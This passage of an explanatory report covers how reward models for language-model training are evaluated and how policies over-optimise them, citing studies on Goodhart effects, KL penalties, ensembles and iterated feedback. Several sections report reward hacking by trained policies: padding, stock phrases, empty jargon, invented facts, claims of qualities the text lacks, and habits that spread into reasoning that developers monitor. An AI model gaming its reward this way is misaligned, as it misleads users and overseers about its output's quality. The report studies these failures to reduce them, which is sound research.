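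The kind of text and the closeness of the comparisons seem to matter more. The first test included a set only if the preferred text was clearly better, while the second excluded sets with large differences in grade. Most scalar models also train on short texts, which are less like research reports than like chat or Quora answers. Scalar models did about as well as the judges on the writing tasks in the first test, but most scored close to chance on WritingPreferenceBench, which excludes texts with obvious faults. This fits the idea that scalar models detect clear differences in quality well and subtle ones badly.

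The newest judge in either test is a September 2025 version of Kimi K2. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so current LLM judges would probably score higher.

### Answers judged by experts

Language models supplied most of the labels in both tests, so neither can establish how well reward models agree with people. For *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) had people with relevant subject knowledge judge 7,323 pairs of answers to 1,618 questions. The English questions come from the Reddit forum that Nakano and colleagues used, and the Chinese ones come from exam papers. The answers are only a few hundred words or characters long.

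Each pair contains answers of similar quality, such as two student answers with nearly the same mark. Annotators identified the key points in an expert-checked reference answer, then chose the answer that covered more of them or declared a tie. Two people judged each pair, which took about seven minutes, and their agreement was substantial (Cohen's kappa of about 0.65). All the judges and reward models in the table also received the reference answer.

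| Judge | All pairs | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Three other people, all with doctorates | 79.9% | not reported |
| GPT-5, as an LLM judge | 62.5% | not reported |
| o1-mini, as an LLM judge | 60.9% | 65.8% |
| RM-R1, 14 billion parameters (generative, built on a DeepSeek model) | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o, as an LLM judge | 57.5% | 63.9% |
| Original Skywork-Reward series, 8 billion (scalar) | 54.0% | 57.6% |
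| Original Skywork-Reward series, 27 billion (scalar) | 52.2% | 55.4% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 47.7% | 49.8% |

The last column is fairer to scalar models because they almost never give two texts the same score. Guessing gets 50% there, and the scalar models do only slightly better. The smaller Skywork model picked the best of four answers 71.8% of the time on RewardBench 2, so it probably scored low here because the texts in each pair were close in quality.

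These results agree with those for research reports. LLM judges did better than scalar models on close comparisons in a test with human labels where length did not predict quality. The judges may have had an extra advantage from the reference answers, which scalar models do not usually learn to use.

Even with a reference answer, GPT-5 was 17 points below the people with doctorates. Judges' most common errors were misidentifying the key points and failing to penalise irrelevant or false statements. They also rarely recognised ties. GPT-4o did best, finding 9% of the ties in English and 15% of those in Chinese.

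Two judges with similar accuracy can still often pick different winners. On the English pairs, GPT-4o and a Qwen2.5 model were each right 62–64% of the time, but they agreed with each other hardly more often than by chance (kappa 0.06).

### Long source material

A reward model may also have to read long sources before it can judge an answer. Tang and colleagues built a test with sources of up to 128,000 tokens. Generative models dropped to chance level on this test at about 4,000 tokens. Tang and colleagues then trained several models on long sources, using the method described earlier.

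Training raised the best eight-billion-parameter model's average score from 31.3 to 43.9, slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 40.9. Guessing would score 37.5, so neither result is good. The trained model did better on pairs alone, with accuracy between 51% and 72% depending on the task. When the models had to rank two texts instead of choosing between them, the trained model's accuracy fell to 38%, and Gemini's was 39%. Both are below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that many answers were unusable, perhaps because of the required format.

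The labels may also be part of the problem. They come from automatic measures instead of people, so a reward model that disagrees with them may sometimes be right. For summaries, the measure is ROUGE-L, which counts the words that a summary shares with a reference in the same order. Fan and colleagues tested a simpler version of ROUGE and found that it matched their annotators on only 55.7% of pairs without ties.

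### Rewordings that should not change the verdict

High accuracy on a test can also depend on accidental features of its texts. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the short texts of the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which text in a pair is better. Some changes are mechanical, such as adding spaces around punctuation marks. Others imitate ordinary variation, such as paraphrases or typing errors, and some apply only to one subject, such as computer code. Nearly all of them affect both texts in a pair equally, so even a change that makes the writing worse should not reverse the verdict.

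The accuracy of all ten reward models fell, whether scalar or generative, small or large. In mathematics, swapping the format of the final answers between the right and wrong solutions cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The scalar model that was most accurate on the original texts lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. A small lead on a public test is therefore a poor reason to choose one reward model over another.

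To make reward models more stable, Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each training text y as y′ and added a penalty for scoring the two differently:

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

Here s is the quality rating in the training data, and α, set to 10, controls the strength of the penalty.

| Part of RewardBench | Standard model: original → altered texts | With the penalty: original → altered texts |
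|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the original texts but raised it on the altered ones, except in the safety part. It helped against many kinds of change, although the training data contained only paraphrases. When the models with and without the penalty each chose the best of 64 answers, an LLM judge preferred the choices of the model with the penalty by up to 59% to 41%, excluding ties. Llama 3 70B was both the judge and the model that wrote the training paraphrases, which may have influenced this result.

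Some changes altered the scores considerably without changing the verdict, so they do not show up in an accuracy figure. Such changes directly affect training in GRPO. If two of the 16 bus reports in a group say the same thing in different words and one scores a point higher, the update favours the higher-scoring report's wording for no good reason.

### Accuracy and usefulness in training

Developers care about a reward model's accuracy mostly as a sign of how well it will work in practice. Malik and colleagues checked this link for best-of-n by having one policy write 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests. Each of 113 reward models then chose the answer it scored highest for each question. The quality of those choices correlated strongly (0.87) with the reward models' results on RewardBench 2.

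Results in reinforcement learning were harder to predict, because greater reward model accuracy made little difference above a modest level. The researchers used 17 different reward models to train the same policy, which initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to about 60.

Compatibility with the policy mattered more. Results fell sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of requests than those used in reinforcement learning. Some top-scoring reward models failed in this way. The researchers advise developers to apply a successful reward model's training method to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model. None of these experiments involved long reports.

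### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

The size of the gaps between scores may explain part of the difference between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n selects only the highest-scoring draft, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Reinforcement learning also uses the gaps, which determine how strongly each update favours one text over another.

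Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analysed this effect mathematically. They measure how far apart a reward model places the texts that a policy is likely to write for a request:

V = ½ × average of (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

where y and y′ are two texts drawn independently from the policy. V is the variance of the scores. The researchers proved that the time needed to raise the average quality by a given amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3) as V shrinks. A low variance makes the initial update small, and they show that the updates cannot then grow quickly.

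With scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.5 for the four bus reports from the start, the variance is about 1.6. Scores of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.47 rank the reports in the same order, so accuracy is identical, but the variance is about 4,600 times smaller. This makes the minimum training time in the formula about 17 times longer.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a small policy, Pythia-2.8B, with several reward models. They treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true measure of quality, so no people judged the results. The learned reward models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy. They also made a version of ArmoRM that kept the order of its scores but reduced the gaps between them. All the scores were on a common scale.

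| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own texts | Accuracy on other models' texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's texts only | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned from an equal mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Learned from other models' texts only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with reduced gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The version with reduced gaps improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Early on, training on one learned reward model raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM directly, but the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

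Across the six reward models other than ArmoRM, early improvement correlated with variance (0.83) but not with accuracy on the policy's own texts (−0.28). An average of variance and accuracy predicted it best (0.94). These correlations show that accuracy can mislead, but they can't show how often, because there were only six models and one of them was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance.

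A large variance also doesn't help if the scores are wrong. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the one that had the largest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and ArmoRM's score did not rise to match. The best reward model also differed between policies.

Uniformly small gaps probably matter less in the original GRPO than in the simpler form that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because that division would largely cancel their effect.

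One part of RewardBench 2 tests the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. It uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. A similar test for reports would compare the scores of two equally good bus reports with the score of a third that gives a false range.

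Public tests may overstate how accurate a reward model will be on the policy it trains. In the table, the reward model that learned only from other models' texts was right on 76% of pairs from those models but only 59% of pairs from the policy it had to train. Drafts from one policy tend to resemble each other, which makes them harder to rank, and GRPO compares only such drafts. A developer training a policy to write council reports would therefore learn more from having people judge pairs of that policy's drafts than from a public test. Judging 200 pairs at 25 minutes each would take about 83 hours and measure accuracy to within about seven points.

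## Why a rising score can stop meaning a better text

A reward model that ranks a policy's current drafts well may rank its later drafts badly, because the scores influence what the policy writes next.

### How selection favours errors

A score can be split into two parts:

score = quality + error

Even if the reward model's errors average zero over all of a policy's drafts, they tend to be positive among the highest-scoring drafts, because a draft can score highly by being good or by being overrated. Suppose quality and error vary independently across bus reports, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 drafts then has an expected score of 2.5, of which 1.25 points are quality and 1.25 are error. With 1,000 drafts, the highest expected score rises to 4.6, and half of it is still error.

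Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for cases where the reward model's error does not depend on the kind of text. Quality's share of the score is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error. Selecting more strongly for high scores still raises quality, but more slowly than it raises the score. Quality can fall only if the error depends on the kind of text.

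An example adapted from Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, shows that errors on ordinary texts alone can make a higher score predict lower quality. Suppose the reward model scores very good and very bad texts perfectly, but for texts within one standard deviation of average quality it makes errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. A text that scores 2 then has an expected quality of about 0.9, while a text that scores 4 has an expected quality of 0.3. Excellent texts are so rare that nearly every text scoring 4 is an ordinary one that the model overrated.

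Training adds a second problem by changing which texts the policy writes. A reward model may have been trained on pairs of bus reports with at most two tables each, in which the report with more tables was usually better. Nothing in those pairs shows that twelve tables are too many. A policy that is rewarded for each extra table will soon write reports unlike any in the reward model's training data. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, describe this as a general pattern in which strong optimisation pushes a policy towards texts that were rare in that data.

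Best-of-n is less prone to this because it can only choose texts that the original policy might write. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that best-of-n and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty both make the original policy's high-scoring texts more likely. If a flaw is more common among those texts than among the rest, stronger optimisation makes it more common in the output.

### An experiment with a simulated judge

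Tracing how quality changes during optimisation takes far more judgements than people can supply. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model, a six-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project that had been trained on human judgements. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model and recorded how the gold model scored the results.

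The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score followed

R(d) = d (α − β d) for best-of-n

R(d) = d (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α sets the initial benefit of optimisation and β sets how quickly the benefit wears off. The researchers attribute β mainly to texts unlike the training data. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The second formula cannot hold close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

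Suppose that in best-of-n, α is 1, β is 0.2, and the learned score rises by 1.2 points for each unit of d. These values are invented, but the researchers observed a roughly straight line for learned scores.

| Drafts per request | d | Learned score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.6 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 3.6 | 1.20 |
| 200 billion | 5 | 6.0 | 0 |

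The gold score peaks where d equals α/2β, or 2.5, and falls back to zero at twice that distance. Sampling sixteen drafts already achieves 79% of the largest possible gain. Reaching the zero point would take about 200 billion drafts, which nobody will sample, so best-of-n would hardly get past the peak in this example. Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each update starts from the policy that the previous one produced.

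KL divergence grows at very different rates under the two methods, so the same d means different things for each. In the experiment, reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. When the researchers compared the methods at equal learned scores, the curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. As they grew, β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, while α in reinforcement learning stayed about constant. More training data also raised the gold score and narrowed its gap to the learned score, but the researchers found no equally clean formula for this effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results, but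 training four times on the same comparisons did not.

Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

### What the simulated judge leaves out

The gold model is right by definition in this experiment. Its labels contain no careless answers or disagreements, and no text can cause it to give a wrong label. Human judges' labels can differ from what the judges would want on reflection, and Gao and colleagues name this as the main thing their set-up leaves out. If a gold model learned from annotators who missed invented charging costs, the scores it gives could keep rising as a policy invented more of them, and the experiment would record an improvement.

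The gold model and the smaller ones all use the GPT-3 architecture, so they may share weaknesses that the gold score cannot reveal. Real over-optimisation could therefore start earlier than it does in these curves. The study also used general instructions, not requests for long reports.

### Later tests of the formulas

The gold score does not always fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis which found that, during optimization against an imperfect reward model, quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

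In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama policies with one to two billion parameters against reward models of similar size, and used the average of two Skywork-Reward-V2 models as the gold score. Unlike the main 2022 experiments, theirs included a KL penalty. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the rise in the learned score had no matching rise in the gold score. In one run, this share grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. But the gold score plateaued, never falling more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak. The researchers credit the KL penalty, and in a single run with a looser penalty, the gold score fell further than in runs with tighter ones.

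An average can stay flat while one quality gets worse. The researchers asked their two policies about studies, laws and towns that do not exist. The policies invented details in 83% and 95% of cases before reinforcement learning, and in 97% and 100% after training with the Qwen reward model.

More preference data reduced the problem in this study too. In best-of-64, 42% of the gain in the learned score was not matched by a gain in the gold score when reward models were trained on 5,000 pairs. That share fell to 25% with 20,000 pairs and 17% with 80,000.

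Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for the data formula missing from the 2022 work. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion on up to 300,000 of its labels. For simplified conditions, they proved that the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. Whichever term is smaller sets the limit. Taken literally, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the possible gain by only about a quarter.

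In their experiments, the highest gold score that best-of-n reached closely followed the square root of log M. But plain log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest model when the labels were noisy. The evidence is therefore strong that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker for the exact formula. The researchers have not yet tested the formula with human labels or by training a policy.

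### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising before quality falls. The learned score cannot show when to stop, because it keeps rising after quality peaks. Someone has to compare outputs from several points in training, which is slow when they are long reports. The stopping point need not be exact. In the worked example, anything from 147 to 22,000 drafts gives at least 96% of the best gold score.

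The formula of Aouad and colleagues also suggests that the limit on KL divergence, K, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Ten times as many comparisons would therefore justify raising K by only about 2.3. The formula does not give K's starting value, which depends on how well judgements about some requests carry over to others.

### What the KL penalty adds

A KL penalty reduces the policy's reward as it moves away from the original policy. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty improved the gold score no more than a stopping rule would. A stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner, but the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. At a given distance, a stronger penalty let the learned score climb higher without any gain in the gold score. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

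The penalty has a deeper weakness, because it measures how much more likely texts have become, not how wrong their scores are. Kwa and colleagues proved that it can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows.

Suppose one report in a million is scored 1,000 points too high. If the policy learns to write such reports 1% of the time and otherwise changes nothing, its average score rises by 10 points. The reports are no better, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08, so the penalty is negligible. If the errors were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a 10-point rise from error alone would require a KL divergence of 50.

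In the favourable case, where errors have light tails and are independent of quality, the proof shows that a policy trained with a weak enough penalty can reach any level of quality. To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one model's scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 and gained less than 0.03 points.

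This makes a complete failure look unlikely for those models, but the texts were short. The longest text written by a language model had 133 tokens, and nobody knows whether errors on reports of 4,000 tokens have similar tails. Light tails also don't rule out the ordinary decline in the 2022 curves. Kwa and colleagues attribute that decline to errors that depend on quality, as in the example with scores of 2 and 4.

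### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, it should be harder for a policy to exploit several at once. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine their scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, or taking the mean and subtracting an amount that grows with the disagreement between models. Taking the lowest score protects against over-optimisation as long as at least one model does not overrate the text. If three models score a bus report that gives a false range at 2.0, 1.8 and −0.5, the mean is 1.1 but the lowest is −0.5.

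Taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models requires their scores to be comparable. But Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so one model might always give the lowest score just because all its scores are shifted down. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solved this by adding a small penalty during training that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero.

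Researchers tested ensembles of reward models on human preference data. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text, and turned each into five reward models. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out pairs. But when two with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 drafts, they disagreed more than half the time.

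An ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining worked best. When it was used to choose summaries by best-of-n, a larger reward model scored them above the original policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85% for a single model. In reinforcement learning, ensembles also gave better results for a given KL divergence. However, evaluation with a separate LLM judge still showed over-optimisation that the larger reward model's scores did not show. That reward model was trained on the same preference data.

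### Why members make the same mistakes

No rule for combining reward models' scores helps when every model in the ensemble overrates the same text. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to be helpful, the policies began to write about half their answers as lists, whether the scores came from the whole ensemble or, for most of its members, from a single model. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and the share was the same among preferred and rejected answers. Summaries also doubled in length.

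A rising score from an ensemble of reward models can stop meaning a better text partly because the models extrapolate in similar ways. Their scores tend to differ on texts near the boundary between good and bad, where the training data gives mixed evidence, and to agree too closely on texts far from anything in that data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards these unfamiliar texts.

Reward models in an ensemble can also share errors because they learn from the same human labels. When most annotators miss a false claim, every model that learns their labels correctly will overrate the text that contains it. Pretraining the models differently cannot remove this error, and training on more labels from similar annotators will reinforce it.

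Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a formula for how much averaging helps. If J members have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean error is

σ² (1/J + ρ (J − 1)/J)

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models cuts the variance to 60% of a single model's, and adding more can't cut it below 50%. In one test, four real evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That estimate may be too low, because the researchers measured errors against another language model, whose own mistakes look like errors that all four share.

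They also proved that disagreement among the members cannot reveal an error they all share. If every member adds two points for a table, their scores are the same as those perfect members would give a report that deserved two more points. Only outside evidence, such as a fact-check, can distinguish the two cases.

Combining models from different developers doesn't guarantee better results either. Wang and colleagues trained a policy on the lower of two scores, one from a Qwen reward model and one from a Llama model. LLM judges preferred its answers to the original policy's 61% of the time, compared with 67% for a policy trained on the Qwen model alone. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a panel of language models made training on school mathematics smoother, but late in training the panel's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

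### Collecting new judgements

Retraining the reward model on judgements of the policy's latest texts gives it evidence it lacked. Gao and colleagues predicted from their formula that splitting the same distance d into k rounds would add β d log k to the final gold score. Going from four rounds to eight would therefore add half as much as going from one to four.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated rounds of reward model and policy training, using a small policy and a gold model as the judge. Over-optimisation shrank as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but most methods gained little after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Training each new reward model on the judgements from all rounds worked much better than using only those from the latest round. Restarting from the original policy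 each round was the safest choice, since policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover.

Checks can also happen within a single run. Wang and colleagues replaced the learned score with the gold score for a random share of texts, and subtracted a penalty if the learned score had been much too high. They made the penalty smaller when checks were more frequent, to keep the expected penalty the same. Checking 2% of texts barely helped, but checking 20% raised the policy's win rate against the original from 67% to 71%.

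A run of that size produces about 307,000 texts. If each were a 3,000-word report, people would need about 12,800 hours to read 20% of them. They would also need to catch what earlier annotators missed. If they overlook the invented costs in the policy's newest reports, their judgements will confirm the reward model's error.

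## What policies learn when trained on these scores

A gold score can show when a policy's texts get worse, but not what the texts are like. Three experiments in which researchers trained policies on learned scores show more about the texts themselves. In the first, the policy became better at writing long texts. In the second, GPT-4 rated the policy's answers highly, but people rated them poorly. In the third, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic".

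### Long texts with three rewards

*LongWriter-Zero*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, trained a policy with 32 billion parameters to write texts of up to 14,000 tokens. The requests came from users of public chatbots, and a language model kept only those that called for long, careful writing. The researchers used GRPO with three rewards:

- **Length:** a language model estimates a suitable range of words for each request, and texts outside the range earn less.
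- **Writing:** a scalar reward model with 72 billion parameters scores the whole text. The researchers fitted it to manually labelled pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.
- **Format:** a check confirms that the output has one planning section followed by one finished text, and penalises repeated content.

For a text of n words and a target range from a to b, the length reward is

- 1 if n is within the range
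- n / a if the text is too short
- (m − n) / (m − b) if the text is too long

where m is a maximum length. For the council's 3,000-word report, the range would be 2,700 to 3,300 words. A report of 2,000 words would earn 0.74. If m were 12,000, a report of 5,000 words would earn 0.80, so being 1,700 words too long would cost less than being 700 words too short.

To put the three rewards on a common scale, the researchers turn each into an advantage within the group before averaging them:

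A = (A_length + A_writing + A_format) / 3

Human preferences thus supply a third of the signal. Suppose the best-written of several bus reports has an advantage of 1.5 for writing, but −1.0 for length because it is too short and −1.0 for repetition. Its average is −0.17, so the update makes the policy slightly less likely to produce that report. Once every report in a group has the right length, the length advantages are all zero and the writing score has more influence.

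In *LongWriter-Zero*, the researchers left out the KL penalty. They had the policy plan each text before writing it. They also trained it on another 30 billion tokens, mostly from books, before reinforcement learning. The paper reports results with and without these additions on WritingBench and Arena-Write. On WritingBench, a language model trained on human annotations grades the texts. On Arena-Write, Qwen2.5-72B compares each text with those of six other models.

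| Model | WritingBench, out of 10 | Arena-Write, Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model, trained to imitate example texts | 8.08 | 964 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 8.04 | 668 |
| With planning | 8.12 | 1221 |
| With planning and extra pretraining (the final model) | 8.69 | 1447 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.55 | 1343 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.68 | 1343 |

Reinforcement learning alone raised the Elo rating from about 200 to more than 600, but imitation still did better. Reinforcement learning overtook imitation once planning was added. Extra pretraining then added 226 points to the reinforcement-learning result and only 7 to the imitation result. The final model's 104-point lead over DeepSeek-R1 implies that the judge would prefer its texts about 65% of the time.

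The Arena-Write ratings may overstate the policy's quality, because the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, is also the base of the reward model. Any preference the two share would raise both the reward and the rating. GPT-4.1, which comes from another developer, gives better evidence. On 200 requests, it preferred the texts of the final model, LongWriter-Zero, to those of six leading models of mid-2025, with win rates from just over 62% to 98%. Three people with undergraduate degrees then compared LongWriter-Zero's texts with those of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. They also preferred LongWriter-Zero overall, but they declared more ties, which lowered its win rate.

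These gains do not extend to factuality. The researchers say their reward model does not cover fine-grained factuality, and the instructions for GPT-4.1 listed relevance, completeness, writing quality, creativity, detail and tone, but not accuracy. A bus report with an invented range could therefore have earned a high reward in training and then won its comparisons.

*LongWriter-Zero* also reports reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score through features that do not improve the text. The policy sometimes began with stock phrases such as "Early morning", which reliably scored well. It repeated passages with slight changes to reach the required length. It also added impressive-sounding terms where they had no purpose. The paper's first version, from June 2025, gives "quantum entanglement", "neural manifold" and "complex systems" as examples, and attributes this use of terms to biases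 in the preference data.

Stronger checks for repetition reduced the most common of these habits but did not eliminate them. The paper gives no count of the final texts that contain them. Readers preferred the texts overall despite these habits, but nobody measured how much better the texts would have been without them.

### High ratings from GPT-4, low ratings from people

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, compared four rewards on shorter texts. They trained policies with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to answer questions and follow general writing instructions. The reference answers average 185 words, and the policies could write at most 1,024 tokens.

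ROUGE-L and BERTScore are older measures that reward similarity to a reference answer, ROUGE-L in wording and BERTScore in meaning. GRM-Llama-3B is a general preference reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on 80,000 pairs from an early Skywork dataset. The paper does not state who labelled the pairs.

The researchers built the fourth reward, PrefBERT, themselves. It has only 150 million parameters and takes both the reference answer and the new one as input. They trained it on 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5, not on pairwise judgements. Training converts each rating s to (s − 1)/4 and minimises the squared difference between that number and the model's prediction. The paper describes the ratings as human but does not explain who gave those in Prometheus, one of the two sources of training data.

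GPT-4 rated the answers to more than 3,000 test requests. Four people then rated the answers to 150 of those requests on the same scale. The table shows results for the larger policy.

| Training of the 3-billion-parameter policy | GPT-4's rating, out of 5 | People's rating, out of 5 | Words per answer | Answers with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 | 29% |
| General preference reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 | 67% |
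| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 | 81% |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 | 24% |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 | 22% |
| Imitation of the reference answers | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 | 16% |

Of the six policies, GPT-4 rated the one trained on the general reward model highest, by a small margin, while human raters placed it above only the imitation policy. By step 60, the policy was writing up to the token limit, and its reward stopped rising. Its answers were more than three and a half times as long as before training, and human raters complained that they were wordy and included unnecessary information. GPT-4 gave them high ratings even though it had been told to be as strict as possible and that answers should be concise.

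The human evidence has weaknesses. All four raters co-wrote the paper. They did not see which model wrote each answer, but they could probably recognise their own system's style, because all five of the PrefBERT policy's published answers open with "Certainly!" and none of the other models' do. The published figures also contain a mistake, since the PrefBERT policy's overall rating of 3.36 is lower than its average on each of the three sets of requests (3.5 to 3.6).

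When the same people ranked the seven answers to each request, the wordy policy had a slightly higher win rate than the untrained one (14.8% against 12.6%), although its rating was far lower. The rankings and ratings therefore conflict on whether training made the policy worse. Neither supports GPT-4's assessment that it was as good as the PrefBERT policy.

The policy trained on PrefBERT avoided the extreme length, perhaps because PrefBERT compares each answer with a reference of normal length. This advantage would be hard to reproduce for a new report on a town's buses, because no reference answer exists. The policy also developed a habit of claiming the qualities its training prompt had asked for, as well as trying to supply them. The prompt asked for clarity and organisation, and one published answer promises a breakdown that "meticulously follows the request, ensuring clarity, organization,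 depth, and insight".

In another published example, the models were asked to say in three sentences who a certain man is. The untrained policy and a much larger model described a film actor. The PrefBERT policy described a technology entrepreneur who had founded a furniture company. The paper's commentary praises the depth and narrative structure of that answer without considering whether it is true.

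### Counselling replies and stories

The October 2026 study by Baldo and colleagues is the most detailed record of how writing habits spread, because it tracked the wording of a policy's texts throughout training. They trained a 35-billion-parameter policy on two tasks for 200 steps each.

The reward models for counselling and story writing both learned from human preferences. In counselling, the policy wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient, and the reward model had learned from about 30,000 preference examples derived from clinical psychologists' annotations. In story writing, the policy worked from 12,414 prompts, and the reward model was one that Fein and colleagues had trained for LitBench using Reddit votes.

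The language model GLM 5.2 judged the results on two benchmarks. On MindEval, it rated the policy's conversations with 50 simulated patients from 1 to 6 on five criteria. On EQ-Bench Creative Writing, it graded 96 stories on 22 criteria, for a total score from 0 to 100.

When the policy trained on the reward model alone, its reward kept rising in both tasks, but quality peaked and then fell. The counselling result fell from a peak of 3.69 to an average of 3.39 over the last 50 steps, and the story result fell from 58.9 to 56.0. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with a simulated judge.

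The texts also became more alike. At first almost no counselling replies began with "Okay", but by the end about 60% did. Almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single "Okay" does no harm in a counselling session, but a patient will notice if most replies begin with it.

About half the fall in the counselling result came from one criterion, which covers natural wording and avoiding repeated phrases and templates. The judge's score for it dropped from 3.29 to 2.52 as the replies became much more formulaic, while the score for clinical accuracy and competence dropped only from 3.66 to 3.54.

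Some replies also failed to reflect what the patient had just said. One patient mentioned meeting his wife after her dental appointment and having ice cream with her. The policy's reply described this as a fond memory and included a question about what she had been like "on that first date" and an offer to talk about something else instead.

The habits also spread to the reasoning that the policy wrote before each story, which the reward model never scored. The share of this reasoning that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, grew from 1% to 59%. Baldo and colleagues point out that the reasoning is part of the context for the answer, so wording that raises the answer's score can spread to the reasoning too. Developers who read a model's reasoning to monitor it would then find more stock phrases and less information.

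### Penalties written during training

The proposed remedy, Dynalize, looks for such habits during training. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 of the policy's texts with their scores and looks for bad habits in those that training is about to reinforce. For each habit, it proposes a penalty that a judge can check on a single text. The system keeps a proposal only if the habit appears in texts for at least two different requests and no existing penalty covers it. It adds at most one penalty at a time.

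A smaller language model then checks every new text against the whole list. The reward becomes

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

A penalty is removed from the list when no text in a step triggers it. The proposals are generated in the background, so training does not have to wait for them.

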